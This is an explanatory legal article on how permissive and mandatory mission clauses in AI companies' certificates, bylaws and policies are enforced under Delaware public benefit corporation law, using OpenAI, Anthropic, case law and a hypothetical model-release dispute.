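# Permissive and mandatory mission clauses in the governing documents of AI companies

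## What makes a mission clause permissive or mandatory?

A mission clause is a term in a company's governing documents that names a purpose other than profit and sets out what the company's managers may or must do about it. Several artificial intelligence (AI) developers have one. The mission of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states its purpose in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Both run their businesses through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. This is unusual for young technology companies.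 *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the norm, in which venture capital investors take seats on a start-up's board and the board answers to the stockholders.

A permissive clause lets managers put the mission above profit without requiring them to. A mandatory clause requires them to weigh, prefer or carry out the mission. The difference matters when mission and profit conflict. Suppose a developer's directors decide to release a highly profitable model that their own safety staff consider dangerous. Whether the company's documents forbid the release, and who could challenge it in court, depends on which document contains the promise, whether its verb is "may" or "shall", and the corporate law of Delaware, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's PBCs are incorporated.

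### The governing documents

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. The certificate must state the company's purposes, but the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows a bare statement that the company may engage in any lawful activity. Founders can also expressly limit that purpose and add any lawful provision that defines or restricts the powers of the company, its directors or its stockholders. These terms bind the board and override the bylaws.

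Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a board that wants to amend the certificate must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the stock entitled to vote must then approve it. The board and stockholders can use the same procedure to change the company's purposes, including a mission written into the certificate. Two rules can make the mission harder to change. A class of stock votes separately on any amendment that would damage its special rights. A certificate can also require a larger majority for a particular step, and only that larger majority can then remove the requirement.

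The bylaws set the corporation's working rules for matters such as meetings, committees and officers, and they cannot contradict the certificate. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and the certificate may give the directors the same power. If it does, the board can vote to remove a safety promise that appears only in the bylaws.

A limited liability company (LLC) has an operating agreement instead of a certificate and bylaws, and a limited partnership has a partnership agreement. OpenAI's for-profit arm was an LLC until its restructuring in October 2025. An operating agreement is a contract, and the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* lets the parties expand, restrict or abolish the managers' duties, except the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a minimal obligation to deal honestly within the bargain. *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating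 Agreement*, a note by the law firm Weil, says that Delaware courts borrow the duties of loyalty and care from corporate law where the agreement is silent. The members change the agreement by the procedure it sets out.

A corporation can also sign a stockholder agreement, a contract with some or all of its investors. The legal basis for these contracts was uncertain for a time. In a Court of Chancery case about the investment bank Moelis, Vice Chancellor Laster held that market practice could not override the statute, under which the board manages the company. The legislature then added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code, which lets a corporation promise stockholders that it will take certain actions, refrain from others, or act only with a named person's consent. The promise is unenforceable to the extent that it contradicts the certificate. Otherwise, the investor has the ordinary remedies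 for breach of contract, and the parties can amend or cancel the agreement among themselves.

Published policies are the weakest of these documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, and the company can rewrite it without a filing or a stockholder vote. A law can still give a policy legal force. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company faces penalties under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, if it fails to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate and narrower policy.

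"Charter" can mean a company's certificate of incorporation, as Delaware lawyers use the word, or the OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles from 2018. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit about the restructuring, uses both meanings. One paragraph has the PBC publish the "OpenAI Charter", and another requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the mission "as set out in the PBC Delaware charter". A reader who confuses the two could mistake a principle on OpenAI's website for a term of its certificate.

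### Duties, lawsuits and damages

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and a court will normally find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith and not serve themselves. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory page on the state's website, adds that loyalty begins with keeping the corporation's conduct consistent with its certificate of incorporation. This gives a mandatory clause much of its force, because directors who knowingly disregard one can be sued for disloyalty as well as poor judgment.

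Under the business judgment rule, courts do not judge whether a business decision was wise. They presume that it should stand, even if it turns out badly, as long as the directors were informed, acted in good faith and, for the most part, had no conflicting interest.

When directors breach their duties, the injured party is usually the corporation, and the directors control whether it sues. The law therefore allows derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf and any damages go to the corporation. The stockholder needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Employees, users and people whom a model might injure generally lack standing to enforce a company's internal duties, even if they have a lot at stake.

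Exculpation narrows the consequences further. A Delaware certificate may free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. Exculpation covers only damages, so a court can still issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the shares that elect the directors can in most cases remove them without going to court or giving a reason. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes such an arrangement, in which the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. But the Foundation may leave this considerable power unused, and if it does, that alone does not give anyone else a claim.

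### Four kinds of clause

Mission clauses range from permissive to mandatory. The weakest permit directors to forgo profit, using "may" or an equivalent phrase. Anthropic writes that Delaware law "expressly permits" the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit with purpose, and that its own purpose clause gives the board "legal latitude". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design Anthropic's governance, uses the verb "allows". Such language protects directors who give up revenue for the mission but creates no grounds for complaint against those who decline to.

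A duty to balance is stronger in form. Directors must weigh the mission alongside the stockholders' interests, as the Delaware Code already requires of every PBC board, but no rule sets how much weight each must get. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* concludes that a PBC's board may therefore choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit selected all its members. It proposes writing the mission's priority into the certificate. Not For Private Gain made the same point about OpenAI's proposed restructuring, arguing that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate adds one.

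Directors who must consider only the mission may not weigh stockholders' interests. OpenAI's current certificate imposes this duty for safety and security issues. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general made the clause a condition of not opposing the restructuring.

Balancing clauses and mission-only clauses both create a duty of consideration, which covers the interests directors may or must weigh, whatever they then decide. A duty of conduct requires the company to do or stop doing a stated thing when a stated condition, or trigger, occurs. Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code can accommodate triggers. It lets most terms of a certificate of incorporation depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if the certificate clearly explains how those facts operate.

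Two of OpenAI's published promises take this form. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain summarizes the Preparedness Framework as committing OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches "critical" capability in certain fields. Both promises are more definite than a duty to balance, but one is in a statement of principles and the other in a policy, so it is much less clear who could enforce them.

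The grammar of a clause is therefore only part of what a reader needs to know. Five questions cover the rest:

1. Whom does the clause bind: the company, its directors, a committee or a parent organization?
2. What must they do: take something into account, put it first, or perform a particular act?
3. By what standard would a court judge them? Honest belief is a low standard, reasonableness a higher one, and a fact that anyone can check leaves the least room for argument.
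4. Who has standing to enforce it?
5. What remedy could that person obtain: damages, an injunction, or only a declaration that someone broke a promise?

### One promise in four drafts

Larkfield AI is a hypothetical Delaware corporation with a new model that would bring in $2 billion in its first year. Its safety team reports that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and that the filter meant to block such help fails in one attempt in ten. A rival will launch a similar model next month. Larkfield's directors have no personal interest in the release. Its certificate of incorporation contains an exculpation clause and one of the following four promises about catastrophic risk. The example assumes that a court would treat any of the four as valid.

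- Permission: "In deciding whether to release a model, the directors may give weight to the risk of catastrophic harm, even at the expense of the stockholders' returns."
- Duty to balance: "In deciding whether to release a model, the directors shall balance the stockholders' returns against the risk of catastrophic harm."
- Mission only: "In deciding whether a model is safe to release, the directors shall consider only the company's mission, which is to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and shall not consider the stockholders' returns."
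- Conduct with a trigger: "If the company's outside testing laboratory finds that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company shall not release it until the laboratory finds that safeguards block such help in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts."

Under the permissive clause, the directors may release the model or hold it back. If they hold it back and a stockholder sues over the lost $2 billion, the clause is their defence. The clause doesn't help a stockholder who objects to the release. She would have to rely on the directors' ordinary duties and show, for example, that the board never looked at the safety report or that the release broke the law, since no certificate allows directors to break the law for profit.

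The duty to balance requires directors to consider the danger before they vote, but little more. If they read the report, question the people who wrote it, discuss the risk and then vote for the revenue, they have balanced, and the business judgment rule protects their decision. Minutes recording those steps would probably be enough to defeat a lawsuit. If the directors carelessly overlooked the report, exculpation would still protect them from damages. The remaining remedy would be an injunction, which is useful only to a stockholder who hears of the decision before the launch.

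The mission-only draft forbids directors from acting for certain reasons. If the board's minutes or emails show that the directors approved the release to secure the stockholders' $2 billion, the directors knowingly broke the certificate, and exculpation is unlikely to protect them. But directors who want to release the model may well find a reason within the mission. They might believe that a rival with worse safeguards will dominate the field if Larkfield waits, or that the model's medical uses will save more people than its misuse will kill. They might even count the revenue in favor of release, as funding for safety research rather than as a return to stockholders.

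These arguments may be sincere. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and commerce. On that view, holding a model back harms the mission as well as profit. A court is badly placed to judge whether the view is right, and would probably ask only whether the directors held it honestly and had informed themselves, so a mandatory mission does not by itself make safety mandatory. An objector can reply, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* does in OpenAI's case, that the company is trying to build AGI but its mission is that AGI should benefit humanity. Directors who treat winning the race as an end in itself have therefore misread their own clause. This reply works against a board whose only reason is speed, but is much weaker against one that can explain why moving faster this time makes people safer.

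A clause's effect also depends on its scope. Larkfield's clause applies to the decision "whether a model is safe to release", and the directors could classify the launch date as a commercial matter outside it. OpenAI's restructuring commitments have the same gap, since according to Not For Private Gain, the company has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security" in them.

Only the trigger takes the decision away from the board. Once the laboratory makes its finding, the directors may not release the model, even if a rival has launched or they sincerely believe a release would serve the mission. A court would have to establish the finding and the release, and would have little business judgment to defer to. A stockholder could sue in the Court of Chancery, which hears actions to enforce certificates. If the clause is worded as a limit on the company's powers, section 124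 of the Delaware Code would also let a stockholder seek an injunction against the release, or the attorney general seek one against unauthorized business. The directors could lawfully repair the filter and return to the laboratory. They could also propose amending the certificate to remove the clause, and investors holding a majority of the votes could approve the change before the launch if they wanted the $2 billion.

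The trigger also has drawbacks. It covers only biological weapons, so the board would keep its usual discretion over a model that could shut down a power grid. A model whose filter blocked 998 of 1,000 attempts would stay off the market even if releasing it would plainly do more good than harm. Drafters who expect advances in the technology to make any threshold they write obsolete have a reasonable case for preferring a duty of consideration. Directors who choose and pay the laboratory, and can dismiss it, also retain some influence over whether the trigger ever operates.

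## Why do most mission clauses protect managers from investors instead of binding them?

Most mission clauses began as a defence for directors who feared that stockholders would sue them for giving up profit for the public good. A few well-known court decisions gave them some reason for that fear. Lawyers drafted the clauses to provide this defence, and legislatures later built them into statutes for the same purpose. The defence works without giving anyone else a right to sue, and most of the statutes expressly withhold that right.

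### Three cases about profit

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, announced that the company would stop paying special dividends and spend the money on expansion. The company also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. Ford said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as he could. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the stock and had begun making cars of their own, sued for a dividend.

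In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not replace it with another. The court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million in dividends. It also lifted a lower court's order against Ford's new smelting plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Under the decision, directors may not withhold profits to spend them on the public instead, but they are almost free to decide how the business should grow.

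Ninety years later the Delaware Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to Craigslist, a classified advertising site whose owners had never tried very hard to make money and where most listings were free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, controlled the company, and eBay had bought 28.4% of the stock in 2004. After eBay launched a competing site in the United States in 2007, the two men staggered the directors' terms, which kept eBay from electing a director on its own. They also issued shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and adopted a poison pill, a plan that dilutes a buyer who builds up too large a holding. They said the pill would protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

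In *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler cancelled the poison pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand. He reasoned that people who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders, and can't use a board's powers against a stockholder to defend a policy that admittedly gives up that value. The ruling didn't require Craigslist to charge for its listings. Newmark and Buckmaster could keep running the business generously, but they couldn't use a poison pill to protect that policy from a co-owner.

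Directors face the strictest rule once they decide to sell the company. They must then get the best price for the stockholders. In 1985 Pantry Pride made a hostile bid for the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon's directors preferred to sell to Forstmann Little at $57.25 a share. They gave it an option to buy two divisions cheaply, a promise not to seek other bids and a $25 million cancellation fee. In return, Forstmann promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue the directors. Pantry Pride then offered $58. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the concessions to Forstmann and held that the directors couldn't accept a lower price for the stockholders in order to protect the noteholders.

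Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, separate two parts of the *Revlon* doctrine. The first sets the goal of the directors' duties in a sale, which is to obtain the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Under the second, the court examines whether the directors acted reasonably instead of presuming that they did. The two parts usually apply together, but a judge can apply one without the other.

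### What directors could already do

These cases restrict fewer decisions than their language suggests. Under the ordinary Delaware rule, directors may consider other people's interests insofar as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Almost any decision a careful company makes can meet that test. Directors who delay an AI model by three months for safety tests can argue that an accident would drive away customers and lead to lawsuits and new regulation. The business judgment rule then keeps a court from reviewing whether they calculated correctly.

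An Illinois appeals court gave managers wide latitude in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights for night games. According to the stockholder who sued him, he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighborhood, while the team lost money. The court dismissed the case, reasoning that a declining neighborhood might eventually hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark, and that the stockholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Henry Ford might well have kept his surplus if he had emphasized market share over his employees when explaining his plans.

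Directors of a conventional company therefore need special protection mainly when they want to make a decision that they openly admit will cost stockholders money, or to reject a higher price for the company because of who is offering it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. He said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. This slightly overstates the law, because in *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011) the Court of Chancery let a board keep blocking a hostile offer that it sincerely thought too low. But the board's reason had to be the price, and directors who thought the price excellent but the buyer dangerous would have had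 a much harder case.

This gap could matter a great deal for an AI developer, because a buyer would acquire the company's most capable models along with its revenue. Closing it would give directors more protection from stockholders, but it would not restrict directors who want to sell.

### Constituency statutes

Legislatures first tried to fill the gap during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Pennsylvania passed a constituency statute in 1983, and more than thirty states now have one, though Delaware does not. Under the typical statute, directors judging the corporation's best interests "may" consider how a decision affects employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. In Pennsylvania, directors need not treat any one group's interest as dominant, including the stockholders'.

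Constituency statutes are permissive. Under New York's, directors expressly owe no one a duty to consider the listed interests or give them any particular weight. A board can cite the jobs at stake when it resists a takeover, but employees can't use the statute to challenge the same board's decision to close a factory. The statutes also apply by default to companies whose founders never chose a public mission, so investors have little reason to read them as a promise about how a particular company will behave.

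### Delaware's public benefit corporation law

The public benefit corporation (PBC) was meant to be more binding. A company that chooses the form names its mission in its certificate of incorporation and takes on a duty worded with "shall". Delaware created the form on August 1, 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). That autumn, however, the law firm Akin Gump described it in the language of a constituency statute. Its *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) says that PBCs "permit" directors to consider social purposes as well as stockholder value. The eight sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter show why a lawyer would choose that word.

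Section 361 applies ordinary corporate law to public benefit corporations except where the subchapter differs. Section 362 requires the certificate of incorporation to identify at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The benefit can be artistic, medical, scientific, religious or almost anything else, and it can be of any size. Sections 363 and 364 cover mergers involving nonprofits and the wording of stock certificates. Section 368 does not change the law for other corporations, so *Revlon* and *eBay* still govern conventional companies.

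Section 365(a) requires a board to balance the interests of the stockholders, the people affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit. Because it doesn't rank the three, a board can give profit a great deal of weight in one decision and very little in the next.

Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. First, the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct. Anthropic's purpose names humanity as the beneficiary of its work, but under this subsection its directors owe no duty to anyone merely for being one of those beneficiaries. Second, a director who makes a balancing decision meets her fiduciary duties to the stockholders and the corporation if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment ...". Lawyers call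 this protection a safe harbor. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the Court of Chancery has already had to consider how it fits with the stricter review that courts usually apply to sales of control.

Under Section 365(c), AI executives can count as "disinterested" even if their stock is worth billions. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest over a balancing decision unless it would also do so at a conventional corporation. Under the same subsection, if there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and of indemnification (the company's payment of its directors' legal costs), unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Directors of a PBC with the usual exculpation clause can therefore neglect the balance altogether and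 in most cases owe no damages.

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses the results. A certificate or bylaws can require more frequent reports, publication or an outside standard, but the law requires none of these. An AI developer could report how many hospitals use its model and leave out how often the model helped someone write malware. Experts similarly told Boston 25 News that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society.

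### The 2020 amendments

Delaware rewrote parts of its subchapter on public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2020, mostly in the companies' favor. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) contained a section on special votes and appraisal rights, the right of a dissenting stockholder to have a court set a cash price for her shares. Under that section, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. The section has since been removed, and a company can now drop its public benefit by an ordinary majority vote under section 242, unless its certificate requires more.

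The amendments also reversed the default on bad faith. Now, when directors with no conflict of interest fail to balance the interests they are required to weigh, the failure does not count as bad faith unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Previously, a company had to write that protection into its certificate.

Delaware also changed section 367, which covers lawsuits. Under the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), stockholders with a large enough holding "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing duty. That wording left a small stockholder room to argue that she could bring another kind of suit, such as a direct claim in her own name. The current version prohibits "any action" over the balancing duty, including individual and derivative suits, unless the plaintiffs meet the ownership threshold.

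The amendments made the PBC form easier to adopt, which has some value if more companies then take on a mission. Veeva Systems, an already publicly traded software company, became a PBC in 2021. But the amendments also made the mission easier to abandon and harder to enforce for every Delaware PBC, however ambitious its stated purpose.

### The first decision on the duty to balance

For thirteen years no court said what section 365 meant in practice. The law review article *To B or not to B* (2017) expected disputes to become more likely after Laureate Education, a for-profit university operator, became the first benefit corporation to register for an initial public offering. *Not For Private Gain* (2025) told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that no reported case had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. Simmerman and colleagues likewise found no direct case law before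 July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

The company in the case, MPower Financing, provides student loans in the United States. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) sets out the facts. By early 2025 MPower was short of cash, and the terms of its debt required it to hold a minimum balance by January 31. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held almost $109 million of that debt and about 25.5% of the common stock. They offered new loans that would let them convert debt into shares at a discount. Converting would give them nearly 85% of the company and reduce the other stockholders' share from 74.5% to 15%.

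Tilden's two designees on the board stepped aside, and three other directors formed a special committee. They hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for a less dilutive deal, and approved the transaction without a stockholder vote. Current and former stockholders sued the committee members for breach of duty and the two firms for helping them.

Cook dismissed the case. He first had to decide whether *Revlon* applied. PBC directors can't owe a duty to seek only the best price, because the statute requires them to balance price against two other interests. Cooley (2026) explains that the court therefore could not review their decision under a standard focused on maximizing price. The court might still examine a PBC board's sale of control more closely than an ordinary decision, asking whether the directors' balancing fell within a range of reasonableness. Cook called this possible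 test "PBC enhanced scrutiny" but did not decide whether to apply it, because the safe harbor was enough to end the case.

The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were disinterested, so they had to show that the directors were uninformed or that their decision was far outside reasonable judgment. On the first point, Cook held that a complaint under the closer standard must plead facts about all three interests. The plaintiffs alleged only that the committee had not searched the market hard enough for a better price. They later argued that "no balancing occurred". According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the court rejected this argument because a plaintiff can't amend a complaint through a later brief, and because they gave no facts to support the claim.

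On the second point, Cook read the phrase about a person of ordinary, sound judgment as a test for waste, which in corporate law means giving up something of value for essentially nothing. Sidley notes that courts rarely find waste. MPower had received cash it needed, so there was no waste.

The first plaintiffs to test the duties of PBC directors were investors who wanted a better price, and the directors used the balancing duty as a defense. The complaint did not allege that the deal would hurt the students who borrow from MPower. The "shall" in section 365(a) therefore had the effect of a "may", because it excused the directors from pursuing the highest price and the lawsuit did not test whether they had pursued the mission instead.

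The same reasoning would protect most decisions to release a dangerous model. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the $2 billion model, were a PBC, directors who read the safety report before voting to release the model would be informed. Owning stock would not normally stop them from counting as disinterested. A decision that brings in $2 billion is hard to call waste, although a court would first have to decide how a test designed for transactions applies to a product launch. The same three conditions would equally protect directors who held the model back.

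This symmetry weakens one of the critics' arguments. Not For Private Gain warned that even directors elected by OpenAI's nonprofit might conclude that their duty to balance required them to choose profit, and that any replacements might have to make the same choice. After *Drakes Landing*, it is hard to imagine that duty forcing a PBC's board to choose profit, though this helps the mission only if the directors want to serve it.

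*Drakes Landing* is also a single trial court ruling on a complaint that challenged the wrong thing, so it doesn't rule out a better complaint. A stockholder who could show from board minutes that the directors never asked how a decision would affect the public would have a real argument that they were uninformed about two of the three interests they must balance. Law firms already advise boards to keep records that would prevent this. Wachtell Lipton (2026) warns that the PBC form is "not a free pass" and advises a clear record that directors considered the relevant interests. Akerman recommends minutes that reflect the balancing. For a well-advised company, the duty to balance is mostly a duty to gather information and write down that the board discussed it.

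Requiring directors to ask for a safety report has some value because the report may persuade them, and the minutes could become evidence if they ignore it. There is no known case yet in which a Delaware court found that directors of a public benefit corporation breached their duty to balance competing interests, or in which a stockholder won an order to pursue a public benefit.

### Who can sue, in numbers

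Under Section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of a company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares are listed on a national exchange, owning shares worth at least $2 million is also enough.

OpenAI is unlisted. It raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Two percent of the company was therefore worth roughly $17 billion in March and $25 billion in November. These figures only approximate the cost of reaching the threshold, which is a proportion of the shares, and few people can buy that much of a private company at any price. In practice, only the company's largest owners, such as the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, or a group of investors who together hold 2% can bring the claim.

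Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Two percent of the company would have been worth $30 billion, but a plaintiff needs only the lesser amount, $2,000,000, which is about 24,100 shares at $83 each. A group of 241 people could meet the threshold together if each spent $8,300 on 100 shares.

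| | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic at its offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on an exchange | No | No | Yes |
| Valuation | $852 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Value of 2% | About $17 billion | $25 billion | $30 billion |
| Smallest holding that allows a suit | About $17 billion | $25 billion | $2 million |

The number of shares a plaintiff needs changes with the share price. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a record of $122.18 on December 3. A plaintiff needed about 27,100 shares at the low and about 16,400 at the record. Anthropic has several classes of stock with different voting rights, but the section 367 threshold depends on the number of shares and their market value, regardless of voting power.

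Going public thus made Anthropic's balancing duty far easier to enforce, at least in theory. But a plaintiff in a derivative suit who meets the ownership threshold must also have owned stock at the time of the decision, so a campaigner can't buy $2 million of shares after a reckless release and sue over it. The plaintiff must usually either ask the board to bring the claim itself or explain why the directors could not judge that request fairly. She must then overcome the safe harbor.

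### What a stockholder could win

Damages are the least likely outcome. They compensate the corporation for its losses, and a company that neglected its mission to make money may have none. Even if it had losses, exculpation would usually protect the directors. Simmerman and colleagues note that in *Drakes Landing*, Cook suggested that the usual exculpation clause would have protected the committee members too.

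An injunction is more plausible. A court could block a merger or another discrete act if the directors had approved it without informing themselves, or order them to decide again with the right information. But if the board then hired experts, held a long meeting and reached the same result, the plaintiff would have gained only a delay. A declaration that the directors had failed to balance the competing interests might embarrass them and help a campaign to replace them, but it would not establish how they should do so in future.

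A holder of 2% of Larkfield who sued and stopped the release would lose her share of the returns on $2 billion of revenue, and she would probably have to pay her lawyers up front. If she prevented a disaster, she would share the gain with everyone who might have been a victim, almost none of whom would have shared the costs. An investor who holds stock to make money would have to be unusually public-spirited to sue.

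Some stockholders might have reasons to put the mission ahead of the company's profits. A foundation with its own charitable purpose could value the mission above its returns. A pension fund with investments across the whole economy could lose more from a catastrophe than it gained from one developer's profits. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Court of Chancery held that the directors of Meta, a conventional corporation, owed no duty to protect their stockholders' other investments. A PBC's directors may at least consider such harm, because the people who suffer it are among those affected by the company's conduct.

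A campaigner could also buy standing to sue a listed company cheaply. If her lawsuit cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, her $2 million holding would lose $200,000, which an advocacy group might consider a reasonable expense. A short seller, who profits when a stock falls, could own just enough shares to sue and bet a much larger sum against the company.

### The model legislation

Other states followed a different template, the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which was promoted by B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies B Corporations. Maryland passed the first version in 2010. Under the model, a company must pursue a general public benefit, meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, and must assess that impact against a third-party standard. Delaware requires only a specific benefit that the company chooses. The model also requires directors to consider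 a list of interests, but they need not prioritize any of them unless the company's articles, the equivalent of a Delaware certificate, do so.

The model also creates a dedicated lawsuit, the benefit enforcement proceeding. Section 305 of B Lab's text makes this proceeding the only way to sue over a company's failure to pursue its public benefit or over a breach of the statute's duties. The section also exempts the company from damages for failing to pursue that benefit. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Benefit enforcement proceeding*, has the same two limits.

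States differ on who can start a benefit enforcement proceeding. California's *Corporations Code section 14623* allows the company itself to sue, as well as any shareholder or director, owners of at least 5% of a parent company, and anyone else specified in the articles or bylaws. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Enforcement of duties of directors and officers* (2023) also allows any shareholder or director to sue, but requires owners of a parent company to hold 10%. Indiana's rule is closer to Delaware's. Under the Indiana Code's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* (2026), shareholders need at least 2% of a class or series of shares, and this threshold does not fall to a dollar amount when a company lists.

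Two of these differences could matter to an AI developer. In California, a single director who lost a vote over a dangerous release could sue without owning any stock, and she would know what the board had discussed. A California company could also name an outside enforcer in its articles, such as a university safety institute or a public-interest law group. Delaware's subchapter has no such provision, and section 367 bars anyone without enough shares from suing over the statutory balance.

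But the model legislation's proceeding has the same weakness as Delaware's. The shareholders who can start it have little to gain, and a company can choose not to let anyone else start it. The duty only requires directors to consider each interest, so even an enforcer with unlimited funds would have trouble proving that directors who had considered them all had done so badly. Although the model's procedure is better, the parties would still argue, much as in Delaware, about whether the board's minutes show that directors considered each interest.

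### The case for leaving directors free

Defenders of this design think it is weak for good reasons. Nearly every decision an AI developer makes helps some people and harms others, and a mission as broad as "benefit humanity" covers both groups. If anyone affected could sue, a rival could challenge a launch, an artist could challenge the training data, and a patient waiting for a new drug could challenge a delay, and each could sincerely cite the same mission. Judges would have to decide how much risk humanity should accept for how much progress, with no special knowledge of the question and no rule to apply. The company would pay for the lawsuits whatever the result, and some plaintiffs would sue mainly to collect a settlement.

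A second argument is that a manager with two masters is answerable to neither, as Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). Directors who owe duties to everybody can justify almost anything by pointing to whichever group it helped. Stockholders are at least a definite group with votes and a common interest in returns. On this view, the law should leave the mission to directors who believe in it and to the people who elect them, and should protect those directors from being sued for that belief. Simmerman and colleagues praise *Drakes Landing* for giving an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose "significant protection and flexibility".

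Not For Private Gain replies that the duty is then "toothless". The second argument fits poorly with the law it is supposed to defend. A PBC's directors already serve three unranked interests, under a test they fail only if they are uninformed, conflicted or wasteful. If a stockholder objects, they can cite the public's interest, and the public can't question them at all. They still answer to whoever can vote them out, but that is true of corporate directors in general and has no particular connection with the mission.

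The stronger objection is that binding clauses would invite opportunistic suits, but it applies to open-ended duties that many people can enforce. Not For Private Gain instead proposed that OpenAI's certificate give the mission priority, and that either the nonprofit have enough power to uphold it or the certificate create an independent means of enforcement. A single named enforcer with no claim to damages could not extract much in a settlement. It might still be timid, ill-informed or too close to the company, and a vague mission would give it little to enforce. These problems call for careful drafting, but they don't justify giving up on enforcement.

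Section 365(c) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company provide in its certificate that a failure to meet the statute's balancing requirement can count as bad faith or disloyalty, which would expose its directors to damages that exculpation can't remove. Founders who are confident that their board will serve the mission could accept this risk at the outset. Most have an understandable reason not to, since they would often be the directors whom a stockholder sued.

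## What did OpenAI's original structure oblige it to do?

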